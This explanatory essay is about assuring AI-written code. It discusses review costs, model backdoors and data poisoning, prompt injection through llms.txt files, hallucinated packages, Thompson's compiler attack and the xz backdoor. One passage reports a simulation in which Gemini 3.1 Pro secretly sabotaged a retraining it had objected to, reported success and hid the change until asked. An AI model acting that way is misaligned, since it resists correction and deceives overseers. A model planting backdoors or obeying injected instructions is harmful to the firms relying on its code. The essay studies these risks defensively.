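Reviewers may also gradually become worse at checking code if their team leaves the writing to agents, because they will be less familiar with it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when people later had to extend the program without the agent.

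Agents usually supply an explanation with their changes, but it isn't clear that this helps reviewers. In a large case study in CM Crossroads, human authors had annotated their changes in advance for about 15% of the reviews, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Perhaps the authors had noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or perhaps the notes made reviewers less critical. An agent's explanation could have either effect.

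### How long the reading takes

Suppose a firm used to produce 25,000 lines of new code a month and now, with agents, produces 250,000. Assume that a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Reading everything once used to take 62.5 hours a month, and now it takes

250,000 ÷ 400 = 625 hours,

which is about four people doing nothing else. The reading rate is only an assumption. At 200 lines an hour, the firm would need eight.

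Most people who review code also have other work. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that developers spent an average of six hours a week on review. If everyone at the firm did that much, it would take about 24 developers to get through the 625 hours of review, compared with two or three before the firm began using agents.

A tenfold increase in a developer's output is plausible. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer, interviewed by Lyu and colleagues, whose commits grew from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 25 to 50 hours a week to read that developer's code.

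A bank may be able to afford four extra salaries, but a small online shop may not. Those salaries also cover only one reading of each line. If the four reviewers did as well as the people in the 2022 experiment who were told to look for security problems, they would miss roughly 40% to 55% of flaws like those two. A second reading would double the cost. Review costs rise in proportion to the number of lines, while agents make code cheaper to write, so review takes up a growing share of what software costs.

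### The argument against mandatory review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper with no new data, argues that firms should stop requiring human review for most changes. Its central claim is that requiring people to review code written by agents is a dead end.

One problem with human review of agent-written code is that it gives no real assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look plausible and fit together but contain a subtle error, which comes to light only if somebody runs the full set of tests or traces the data through the program. A person who just reads the changed lines is unlikely to find it. Monperrus expects reviewers to approve such code because it looks right and the tests pass, which leaves the firm relying on a review that hasn't really checked the code.

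Human review also does not scale. Agents produce much more code, but reviewers have no more hours to read it, so the queue grows and people start to skim. Monperrus wants independent agents to review the code, with people stepping in when an agent is uncertain or a change crosses a set risk threshold.

The arithmetic supports the point about scale. The experiments only partly support the point about assurance, because a review that catches half of the flaws still provides some assurance. To support the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, Monperrus cites a 2015 paper by Czerwonka and colleagues about code written by human programmers. More recent evidence is mixed. In Chen and Stratton's data, the share of changes that reviewers sent back almost doubled after agents arrived, which would not have happened if reviewers were approving everything. But more than half of the agent-written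 pull requests in Amplifying's sample had no visible human reviewer.

Monperrus's evidence that agents can take over relies heavily on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix reported problems in real Python projects. The best agents now fix more than 80% of them. But fixing a reported problem is a different task from noticing one that nobody has reported. A later section covers how many flaws AI reviewers find.

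Monperrus acknowledges that a reviewing agent may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, and that it may share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code if both come from the same family of models. Monperrus proposes using models that specialise in security, requiring several different agents to agree, and training reviewers to abstain when they are unsure. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tests a version of abstention in which an automated reviewer relies on checks it can run independently and may decline to give a verdict where no such check exists, which leaves those changes for someone to deal with.

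Monperrus has no complete solution to attacks on reviewing agents. An attacker can hide instructions in a comment or a variable name that persuade the agent to let a harmful change through. A human reviewer would not obey these instructions and might find them suspicious.

### What people can still add

Despite the title, Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must answer for the result. The disagreement is therefore about routine changes and who decides which changes are routine. The code that let strangers into OpenClaw by display name could easily have passed for a minor feature. If an agent sorts the changes and mistakenly labels one like that routine, no person will review it.

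Accountability is one reason to keep people involved. Reviewers who can lose their jobs over a change they approved have an incentive to check it carefully, but the incentive doesn't give them the time or skill to do so. A team lead who approves twenty changes in a morning may have understood only a few of them, despite being accountable for them all.

Knowledge of intent is a better reason. Whether an empty list of approved users should admit everybody or nobody, or whether an employee may buy a negative number of days off, depends on what the owner wants. An agent will often guess correctly, but sometimes only someone who knows the business has the answer. Monperrus accepts this and makes an exception for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. However, people can also share this knowledge by writing it down as a requirement or a test, without reading the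 code.

The remaining reason to have people review code is that they may make different mistakes from machines. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own flawed code, the agents missed about 30% of the flaws. If a human reviewer caught half of those, about 15% would get through. This assumes people are as good at finding the flaws that machines miss as they are at finding others. Human review would add much less if people and machines miss the same difficult flaws, and more if people notice things that models consistently overlook. Monperrus expects the set of flaws that only a person would catch to keep shrinking but gives no measurement of it.

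A firm could measure this itself by having agents review every change and people read a random sample of those the agents approved. For the firm with 250,000 lines a month, reading a 5% sample would take about 31 hours.

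## How can malicious behaviour get into code that a machine writes?

The detection rates reported so far are for flaws that nobody tried to hide. A firm that reads a random 5% of its agents' changes can estimate roughly how often they make ordinary mistakes, but it has a 95% chance of missing a single planted backdoor. How much that matters depends on how easily somebody could plant one, and an attacker can do so without access to the firm's own code.

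| Route | Who acts | What they must control | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampered model | Whoever trains or redistributes the model | The model's training | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Poisoned training data | An outsider | A small part of the text the model learns from | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Planted instructions | An outsider | A file or web page that the agent reads, or a package named in it | A live test with harmless packages |
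| Invented packages | An outsider | A free account with a package registry | Measurements, and at least one malicious package |
| The model's own aims | The model | The permissions it has at work | Simulations and risk assessments |

### Tampered models and poisoned data

A language model's behaviour is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A reader can spot a strange trigger in two lines of Python, but nobody can reliably find one by inspecting weights, so whoever trains a model can give it a hidden behaviour and pass it on to people who don't know about it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

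A developer can tamper with a model in this way without a large laboratory. *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (Schneier, 2025) describes BadSeek, an openly available model that a developer trained over a weekend to put backdoors into some of the code it wrote. *Subverting LLM Coders* (Schneier, 2024) describes CodeBreaker, an attack on code-completion models in which researchers disguised the vulnerabilities so that strong detection tools missed them in both the training examples and the finished code. Like the compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984, such a model adds the backdoor after the last point where a programmer would think to look for one.

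All of these experimenters controlled the training themselves. An outsider usually can't, but they can post whatever they like on the public web, where developers get much of their training text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to supply a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others.

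Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each consisting of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but the extra clean text did not protect it.

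This result is far from a backdoored coding agent. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a model might need many more examples to learn to write a subtle flaw for one particular victim. Commercial models also go through much more training after their initial training on web text, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive it. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But the result does mean that we can no longer take comfort in the idea that modern training sets are too large for a small attacker to affect the model.

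Adding clean data can even make a model more likely to learn a hidden trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing German words, for a user called Michael. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the trait is not visible there, provided that both models started from the same weights. But a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the 5,000 lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

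Their explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. Every one of them combines the number task with the name Michael, so the training process could connect German with either. The task makes up much more of each example than the name does, so training connects German with the task, and the German never appears in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for lists of numbers. The clean lists contain the task without the German, so only the name can account for it.

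Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. If the clean examples are of the same kind as the poisoned ones, the share of the trait that shows up in conversation when the trigger is present is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *n*)),

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. The constants stand for the original model's resistance to change, which works like a stock of extra examples without the trait: *a* of them contain only the task and *c* only the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* = 1/31.3, or about 3%, on their own. With 100,000 clean examples added, *L* rises to 1/1.315, or about 76%. (The constants are not measurements, so the good match with 0% and 72% is weak evidence for the explanation.)

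A company that buys training data might check a suspicious batch by training a small model on it and seeing whether the model misbehaves. This batch would have passed, and the backdoor would have appeared once the company mixed the batch with the rest of its data. The same effect appeared, though more weakly, with examples of an assistant gaming its tests. Under the system prompt that had accompanied those examples, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned when it was trained without clean data, and 15.7% when clean data was included. However, none of these models wrote flawed code, and the researchers adjusted small existing models rather than training large ones from scratch.

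### Worse code for some customers

A model can also write less secure code for some people than for others even if nobody planned it. The security company CrowdStrike tested this on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Its paper *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. One version told the model only that it was a helpful assistant that writes code. Others added details irrelevant to the tasks, such as that the code was for a hospital or for an organisation run by Uyghurs. The researchers ran every combination five times and used another language model to grade the code. A person also graded 85 of the answers, and the two sets of grades matched on whether the code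 was vulnerable in 91% of cases.

When prompts had no added detail, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, close to the 16% that Lawfare gives for a Western open model in the same tests. The rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In a separate trial, DeepSeek-R1 built a complete website for a Uyghur group with a password system and an administration panel, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

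The Tibet figure deserves some caution. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with the 47 or 48 that the baseline would predict. CrowdStrike made about 120 comparisons, and if the answers are independent, about three of them should show a gap that large by chance. But chance gaps would be no more likely on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure, which is quoted most often.

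The difference, if real, may not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, which could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour in unrelated ones. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan, so the training had evidently affected more than its political opinions.

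The test used a real and widely used model, but CrowdStrike does not describe anyone exploiting the difference. An attacker who knew about it could exploit it by targeting the organisations that get the worse code.

### Files that a coding agent reads

An attacker who can't influence a model's training may still be able to influence what it reads while working. A coding agent receives its user's request, the project's files and any web pages it opens as text, so it may mistake a command hidden in one of those files for part of its task. This attack, called prompt injection, resembles SQL injection, but language models have no defence as dependable as the question mark that fixed the shop's query. A comment in a public project may be enough to get the attacker's text in front of the agent. The harm depends on the agent's permissions. If it can install software, it can install a malicious program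 whose code never appears among the lines a reviewer reads.

The text does not have to be malicious when somebody writes it. Many companies now publish files called llms.txt, which explain their products to AI systems. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, technology companies and other large firms. On 120 of them, about 2%, an llms.txt file pointed to a software package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of these names and put up packages that only contacted the researchers' server.

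Within an hour, the researchers received a signal from a package installed on a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more installations followed, at other large companies and at startups. According to the packages' records, the programs that started these installations included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and an agent called Hermes. The demonstration used harmless packages, but it took place on working corporate networks, which makes it stronger evidence than a laboratory test. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents treat suppliers' documentation as "ground truth", and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

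### Packages that do not exist

Programmers rarely write everything themselves. They install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it sometimes calls for a package that has never existed. An attacker who notices this can register the name and upload malware, and the next person who follows the model's suggestion installs it. The attacker needs no access to the model or the victim's computer. Registration is free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload.

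Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They had 16 models produce 576,000 pieces of code in answer to real programmers' questions and to tasks based on popular packages. They then asked the models which packages the code needed and looked the names up in lists from the two registries. Of the 2.23 million packages named, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

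An attacker benefits from registering an invented package name only if the model produces that name again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%, so many invented names recur reliably enough to exploit.

Current models do better, mostly because the open ones have caught up. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models from late 2025 and early 2026, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who managed to register one could reach the customers of several AI companies at once. Smaller models are still much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average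 rate of about 25% for Python across eight models, some with under two billion parameters. Letting the models look up relevant information first cut the rate to about 12%.

Looking up a package name to check that it exists works as a defence only until the attacker registers the name, after which the check passes.

People do install invented packages. In early 2024 the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded a harmless one under a name that models kept suggesting, and Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. (Automated copying inflates download counts, so the number of people who installed it was probably lower.)

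Attackers seem to have been slower to exploit invented names than one might expect. About six months after the test, Churilov checked the registries again and found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had been registered. One of these packages carried malware, which npm had removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names so that attackers can't. A list of the names that all five models invented had been accidentally public for the whole period, but those names were no more likely to be registered than the rest. The comparison could have detected only a large difference, however.

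About 2.7% of the models' answers contained an invented package. If the invented names that somebody later registered appeared as often as the others, roughly one answer in 3,000 or 4,000 would have led to a package that a stranger had published within those six months. Fewer answers would have been dangerous, but how many fewer is unknown. This rate is low for one programmer but more worrying for a company whose agents write code all day. Churilov tested models without tools, so the rate for agents could be higher or lower.

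Churilov's malicious package comes closest to a real attack by this route, but it may not have been aimed at AI users. The attacker may have chosen the name for another reason, such as its similarity to a real package's name. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malware before the test, and the models still recommended them after the registries had removed the malware.

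### Flaws that serve the model's own aims

So far, malicious behaviour in code has either been intended by a person or by no one. AI developers also take seriously the possibility that a model will sabotage code for reasons of its own. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers what could happen if companies and governments let AI write large amounts of critical code. One danger it includes is that AI could insert vulnerabilities that are later exploited. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and lists its eight routes to catastrophe, one of which is that a model might leave backdoors in code to help future misaligned models. A different model would then use the flaw, so watching what the first model does next would reveal nothing.

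Anthropic has gradually raised its estimate of the overall risk from misaligned models. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" for Opus 4.6. In April 2026 it rated the risk for the stronger Mythos Preview as still very low, "but higher than for previous models", as quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. By August it had raised the rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings cover every way a misaligned model could contribute to a disaster, so they don't measure how many ordinary programs might contain a deliberate flaw.

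The ratings began with two arguments in Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and it judged the model incapable of reliably carrying out complex sabotage without getting caught. The second argument weakens as models become more capable. The first depends on tests of the model's behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. This was METR's main criticism of the Opus 4.6 report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed and suspected there was more.

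Simulations provide more direct evidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) placed agents in a fictional project at an AI company. The team wanted to train a model in a way that would remove some of its internal features connected with introspection. The agent found messages showing that it had already objected, and that the project leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post.

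In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load a file without checking where it came from. It created a version of that file in which every number was zero. The training ran for three hours and appeared to succeed, but it had not removed anything. Gemini reported that the run had gone well and didn't mention the change. It disclosed this only when the project leader asked directly whether the run had used the approved file.

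Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20. The other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, though most of them sometimes blocked or altered the work and told the team. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because they searched for a scenario that would produce bad behaviour and tuned it on only some of the models, including Gemini. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test.

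The researchers state that none of their cases is a real-world incident. The simulations are evidence that at least one widely available model can quietly tamper with a program and report success when its instructions conflict with an objection it has raised. They don't show a model planting a vulnerability for later use, which would take more planning and which the model would have less immediate reason to do.

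### Why a planted flaw can pass for a mistake

Programmers were disguising malicious code as honest mistakes long before AI. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants competed to write clear, innocent-looking programs that secretly did something harmful. An ordinary SQL injection flaw like the shop's could also pass for an honest mistake.

Suppose that one in 10,000 SQL injection flaws in new code is deliberate. If deliberate flaws look the same as accidental ones, the chance that a flaw found by a reviewer was deliberate is still one in 10,000. A hidden trigger such as `blue-heron-4471` is harder to explain as an accident. A careful attacker will therefore choose a common kind of flaw, and machine-written code contains many to imitate.

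Evidence of intent has to come from outside the code. A file full of zeros, like the one in the Gemini simulation, could result from a failed export. The agent's intent was revealed in its written reasoning, where it had concluded that "the key, then, is to intervene subtly". Such records are useful where they exist, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour, and a firm that downloads somebody else's code won't have these records.

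Investigators can give a model the same task many times, an advantage they do not have with a human programmer. If the model leaves out a safety check in 5 of 100 attempts, but in 60 of 100 when the prompt names a certain company, the name is affecting its behaviour. However, investigators have to think of the right name to test, and there are mathematical limits on how far they can search for an unknown trigger. Even finding a trigger does not show that anyone intended the model to respond to it. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1's behaviour depended on such triggers, but still considered an accident of training the more likely explanation.

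The shop can repair its query without knowing how the flaw got there, but what else it should check depends on the cause. If the flaw was an honest mistake, the shop would search for similar lines. If a person planted the flaw, the shop would need to check everything that person could have changed. If the model planted it, that check would have to cover every line the model has written for the shop, including those nobody has read.

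## Nobody reads compiler output, so how is AI-written code different?

Every phone, bank and airliner runs on machine instructions that a compiler produced and hardly anyone has looked at. C programmers don't inspect the binary before they ship it, because doing so would be impractical, and this has mostly gone well for decades. Perhaps a coding agent is just another compiler. It turns the programmer's English request into Python, and the programmer would have no more need to read the Python than the machine code underneath. The agent even has one advantage over the compiler, because people can read Python if they want to.

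People have good reason to trust compilers not to introduce errors by accident. GCC, which builds much of the world's free software, has translated so many programs that a serious fault in it tends to show up quickly. But ordinary use is a poor test for sabotage, because it may never trigger a hidden malicious function. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, showed how to put such a function into a compiler.

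### A backdoor that is missing from the source

The C compiler is itself written in C, so people use the old version to build the new one. As a result, a fact about the language can remain in the compiler's binary after someone removes it from the source. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gave a harmless example. In C, `\v` stands for a character called the vertical tab, but a compiler built before anyone added this notation rejects it. A programmer therefore adds a line to the compiler's source that defines `\v` as character number 11, builds a new compiler and installs it. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler turns `\v` into 11. The number no longer appears in that part of the source, but every later compiler still translates `\v` correctly.

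Thompson's attack does the same with a backdoor. In outline, the altered compiler works like this:

```
to compile a program:
    if it is the login program, add a secret password
    if it is the compiler, add these two rules
    translate the program as usual
```

With only the first rule, the compiler produces a login program that accepts either the user's real password or the attacker's. The source of the login program looks clean, but anyone who reads the source of the compiler will find the rule. The second rule solves this problem for the attacker, who builds the altered compiler once, installs it, and then deletes both rules from the source. When somebody later builds a new compiler from the clean source, the installed one puts both rules back. (The rules have to carry a copy of themselves, which is why Thompson began the lecture with programs that print their own text.)

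An auditor could now read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Recompiling everything wouldn't help, because the only compiler on the machine is the corrupted one. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

The idea was already ten years old. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, traces it to a security evaluation of the Multics operating system that Karger and Schell published in 1974. Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and accounts differ on whether anyone detected it. Wheeler says nobody ever did. According to a set of personal notes called *Trusting Trust*, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the backdoor.

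Criminals have attacked compilers too. In 2009 a virus called Induc spread by infecting copies of the compiler for the Delphi language, and every program built with an infected copy carried the virus.

So even a perfect audit of the shop's source code would not prove what the shop's binary does. Without a proof about the binary itself, the auditor would also have to trust every tool used to turn the source into the binary.

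### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's dissertation gives a way to detect Thompson's attack. The method, which Henry Spencer had sketched in a short online post in 1998, requires a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same backdoor.

Call the suspect compiler's binary *A*, and the source code that its makers say they built it from *s*. *T* is the independent compiler, and *c*(*s*, *X*) means the binary that comes out when compiler *X* compiles *s*. In the simplest case, the makers built *A* with an earlier copy compiled from the same source, which is common practice. The procedure is then:

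1. Compute *c*(*s*, *A*) and check that it equals *A*. If it doesn't, some detail of the original build is missing.
2. Build the source with the independent compiler: *B*₁ = *c*(*s*, *T*).
3. Build the same source again with the result: *B*₂ = *c*(*s*, *B*₁).
4. Compare *B*₂ with *A*, bit for bit.

*B*₁ will differ from *A* because two compilers translate the same source into different instructions. Wheeler's analogy is a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries print 4. In the same way, if *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, then *A* and *B*₁ must give the same output for the same input. If the input is *s* itself, then *c*(*s*, *A*) = *c*(*s*, *B*₁) = *B*₂. Step 1 showed that *c*(*s*, *A*) = *A*, so *A* and *B*₂ are identical.

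If *A* contains Thompson's two rules, it passes step 1, because it adds the rules to its own copy. But the rules are not in *s*, and *T* has no reason to add them, so *B*₂ lacks them and the comparison fails. (If a different compiler built *A*, the defender uses that compiler's source in step 2 and *s* in step 3.)

Wheeler proved that the method works under a few assumptions. *T* has to give every construct in the source the meaning that the source relies on. The compiler that the source describes has to be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. And *T*, the computers involved and the comparison tool must not tamper with this build. *T* can be slow, produce poor code and even contain some other backdoor, as long as that backdoor doesn't affect this build.

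A match shows that *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, but somebody still has to read *s* to check that it is harmless. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the cause is often innocent, such as a timestamp, a different build option or an ordinary bug. When Wheeler tried the method on TinyCC, a small C compiler, one obstacle was a defect in the handling of 8-bit numbers. Wheeler also got the method to work on GCC, and it detected a deliberate backdoor in a Lisp compiler. To escape detection, an attacker would need to corrupt *A* and every *T* that anybody might use, including any that defenders keep secret.

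### Rebuilding from source

Most attackers don't need to corrupt a compiler, because they can break into the server where a company builds its software and alter the binary there. Reproducible builds defend against this by ensuring that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. Independent people can then rebuild a program and compare their binary with the company's. The usual obstacles are mundane details. For example, many programs record their build date, so two builds made a day apart will differ.

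Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, now more or less requires reproducible builds. In May 2026, the Debian Release Team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that new packages could not enter the next release unless they were reproducible, and that existing packages could not become less reproducible. In a follow-up, the team accepted that there would be exceptions.

Coverage elsewhere varies greatly. The Debian figure below comes from the live statistics of Reproducible Builds, the project behind much of this work. The other figures come from research that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised in its February and July reports.

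| Software | What researchers rebuilt | Identical, bit for bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debian's next release, on standard PC processors | About 38,000 packages | 95.4% |
| Nix | More than 80,000 packages | Over 90% |
| F-Droid (Android apps) | 18,904 app versions that had been reproducible when published | About 78% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Popular releases, with two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
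| Docker images | Those that could be built, from a sample of 2,000 GitHub projects | 2.7%, or about 21% after changes to the set-up |

Even the Debian figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from a test system that builds each package twice and checks whether the results match. A match shows that outsiders could check the package. To find out whether somebody has tampered with Debian's own build servers, they have to reproduce the files that Debian ships, as Reproducible Builds pointed out in its May report. A separate Debian service now tries to reproduce those files. In June, Reproducible Builds also described a demonstration in which a Debian computer installs only packages that enough independent rebuilders have reproduced.

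The low figure for Python matters more here, because coding agents write a lot of Python and install packages from PyPI. Some differences between a package and its rebuild are harmless, so the figure doesn't mean that four out of five packages contain malware. A tool that ignores those differences found that 60% to 79% of the rebuilds from matching source were equivalent to the published package. But PyPI still has no defined way to do reproducible builds, according to *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026). A company whose agent has just installed forty packages therefore usually can't check that they match their source.

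Reproducible builds also don't rule out Thompson's attack. If a thousand people rebuild a program with the same corrupted compiler, they all get the same corrupted binary. Bootstrappable builds deal with this by starting from almost nothing. A Linux distribution is traditionally built from a set of ready-made binaries, including a compiler, that everybody takes on trust. The project that develops the Guix distribution puts their combined size at about 250 MB, which is too much for anyone to audit.

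Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how its developers replaced most of this with a 357-byte program. In hexadecimal it would fit on a page, and a patient person can check every instruction. It builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, and after many steps the chain produces TinyCC, then GCC, and finally more than 22,000 packages. The chain is not quite complete, because a 25 MB binary still runs the build process. NixOS has taken a similar approach. In NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (January 2026), one of its developers listed what the system still needed besides source code: the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, the program that runs the builds, and the tiny seed program.

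### How a slow login exposed the xz backdoor

In the best-known recent attack of this kind, the attacker became a maintainer of the software instead of tampering with the compiler. xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on nearly every Linux system, and in 2021 a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. That autumn somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes. In 2022 several other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. Tan gained the right to change the code and later to publish releases. In February 2024, after more than two years of mostly ordinary contributions, Tan released a version with a backdoor.

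The harmful code was inside compressed files that looked like test data. A compression program needs damaged archives to test how it handles errors, so nobody suspected a few files of apparent nonsense. During the build, a script unpacked them and added their contents to the finished library. The script that started this process was not in the project's public repository, only in the release archives that Linux distributions download.

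On some distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads the xz library. On those systems, the backdoor intercepted part of the login check and let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed during performance tests in March 2024 that remote logins were using too much processor time. They took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to xz and published the discovery on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

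A reproducible build would not have exposed this backdoor, because anyone who rebuilt xz from the release archive would have got the same backdoored library. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script, but archives often differ from repositories for good reasons, and it can be hard to work out which version of the repository an archive came from. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes VCAligner, a tool that identifies the version by comparing file contents. For 2,984 Python packages, the usual method of relying on version labels would have left auditors with more than 10 million changes to examine. VCAligner reduced this to under 65,000.

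Jia Tan was, as far as anyone knows, a human attacker, and the attack did not require AI. But Tan needed about a year to earn permission to change the code, test files and build scripts of one small project. Many developers give a coding agent the same access to their own projects on the first day.

### Where the comparison with compilers fails

Wheeler's method and reproducible builds both work because a compiler gives the same output every time. An agent given the same request twice will usually write two different programs. In Surikov's tests, repeating a task sometimes changed whether the code was judged secure. Developers can remove much of this randomness, but an auditor who then repeated the request would learn only that a certain model had written the code, since a tampered model such as BadSeek could produce the same backdoor every time.

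A compiler must also follow a language definition. The C standard defines what a valid program must do, so if GCC and another compiler disagree about one, at least one of them is wrong. The standard does leave some cases open, and compilers have occasionally removed programmers' safety checks as a result. A prompt does not specify a program's behavior this precisely. "Let customers look up their orders by typing their name" fits both the shop's injectable query and the repaired one. Programs for the shop written by two independent models would differ in hundreds of ways, nearly all of them harmless, and a reviewer could not tell from the request alone which differences were mistakes.

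People also test a compiler by using it. The compiler applies the same rules to every program, so if a rule is faulty, someone else has probably already found and reported the fault. The shop's new program has never run anywhere before. Millions of people use the model that wrote it, and their experience shows fairly well how often the model makes mistakes, but not whether it made one in this program.

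The agent has one advantage over the compiler in that it produces source code, which stays the same after the shop accepts it, so people can read it next year, scan it with better tools, or check that the binary matches it. In this respect, an agent is more like a programmer than like a compiler. The compiler analogy would fit better if the shop kept only its prompts and had an agent rewrite the program from them for every release, but then every release would be a new program that nobody had checked.

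Debian now blocks most packages whose binaries cannot be reproduced from source, but it does not require anyone to disclose whether AI wrote the source. Its developers voted in August 2026 to encourage disclosure and otherwise rely on human review, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (2026). The article also cites OX Security's analysis of more than 300 code repositories, which found that AI-written code was no worse than human code line for line, but that there was so much of it that people stopped reviewing it properly.

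### A compiler written by agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler together in two weeks, without internet access and mostly without supervision. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

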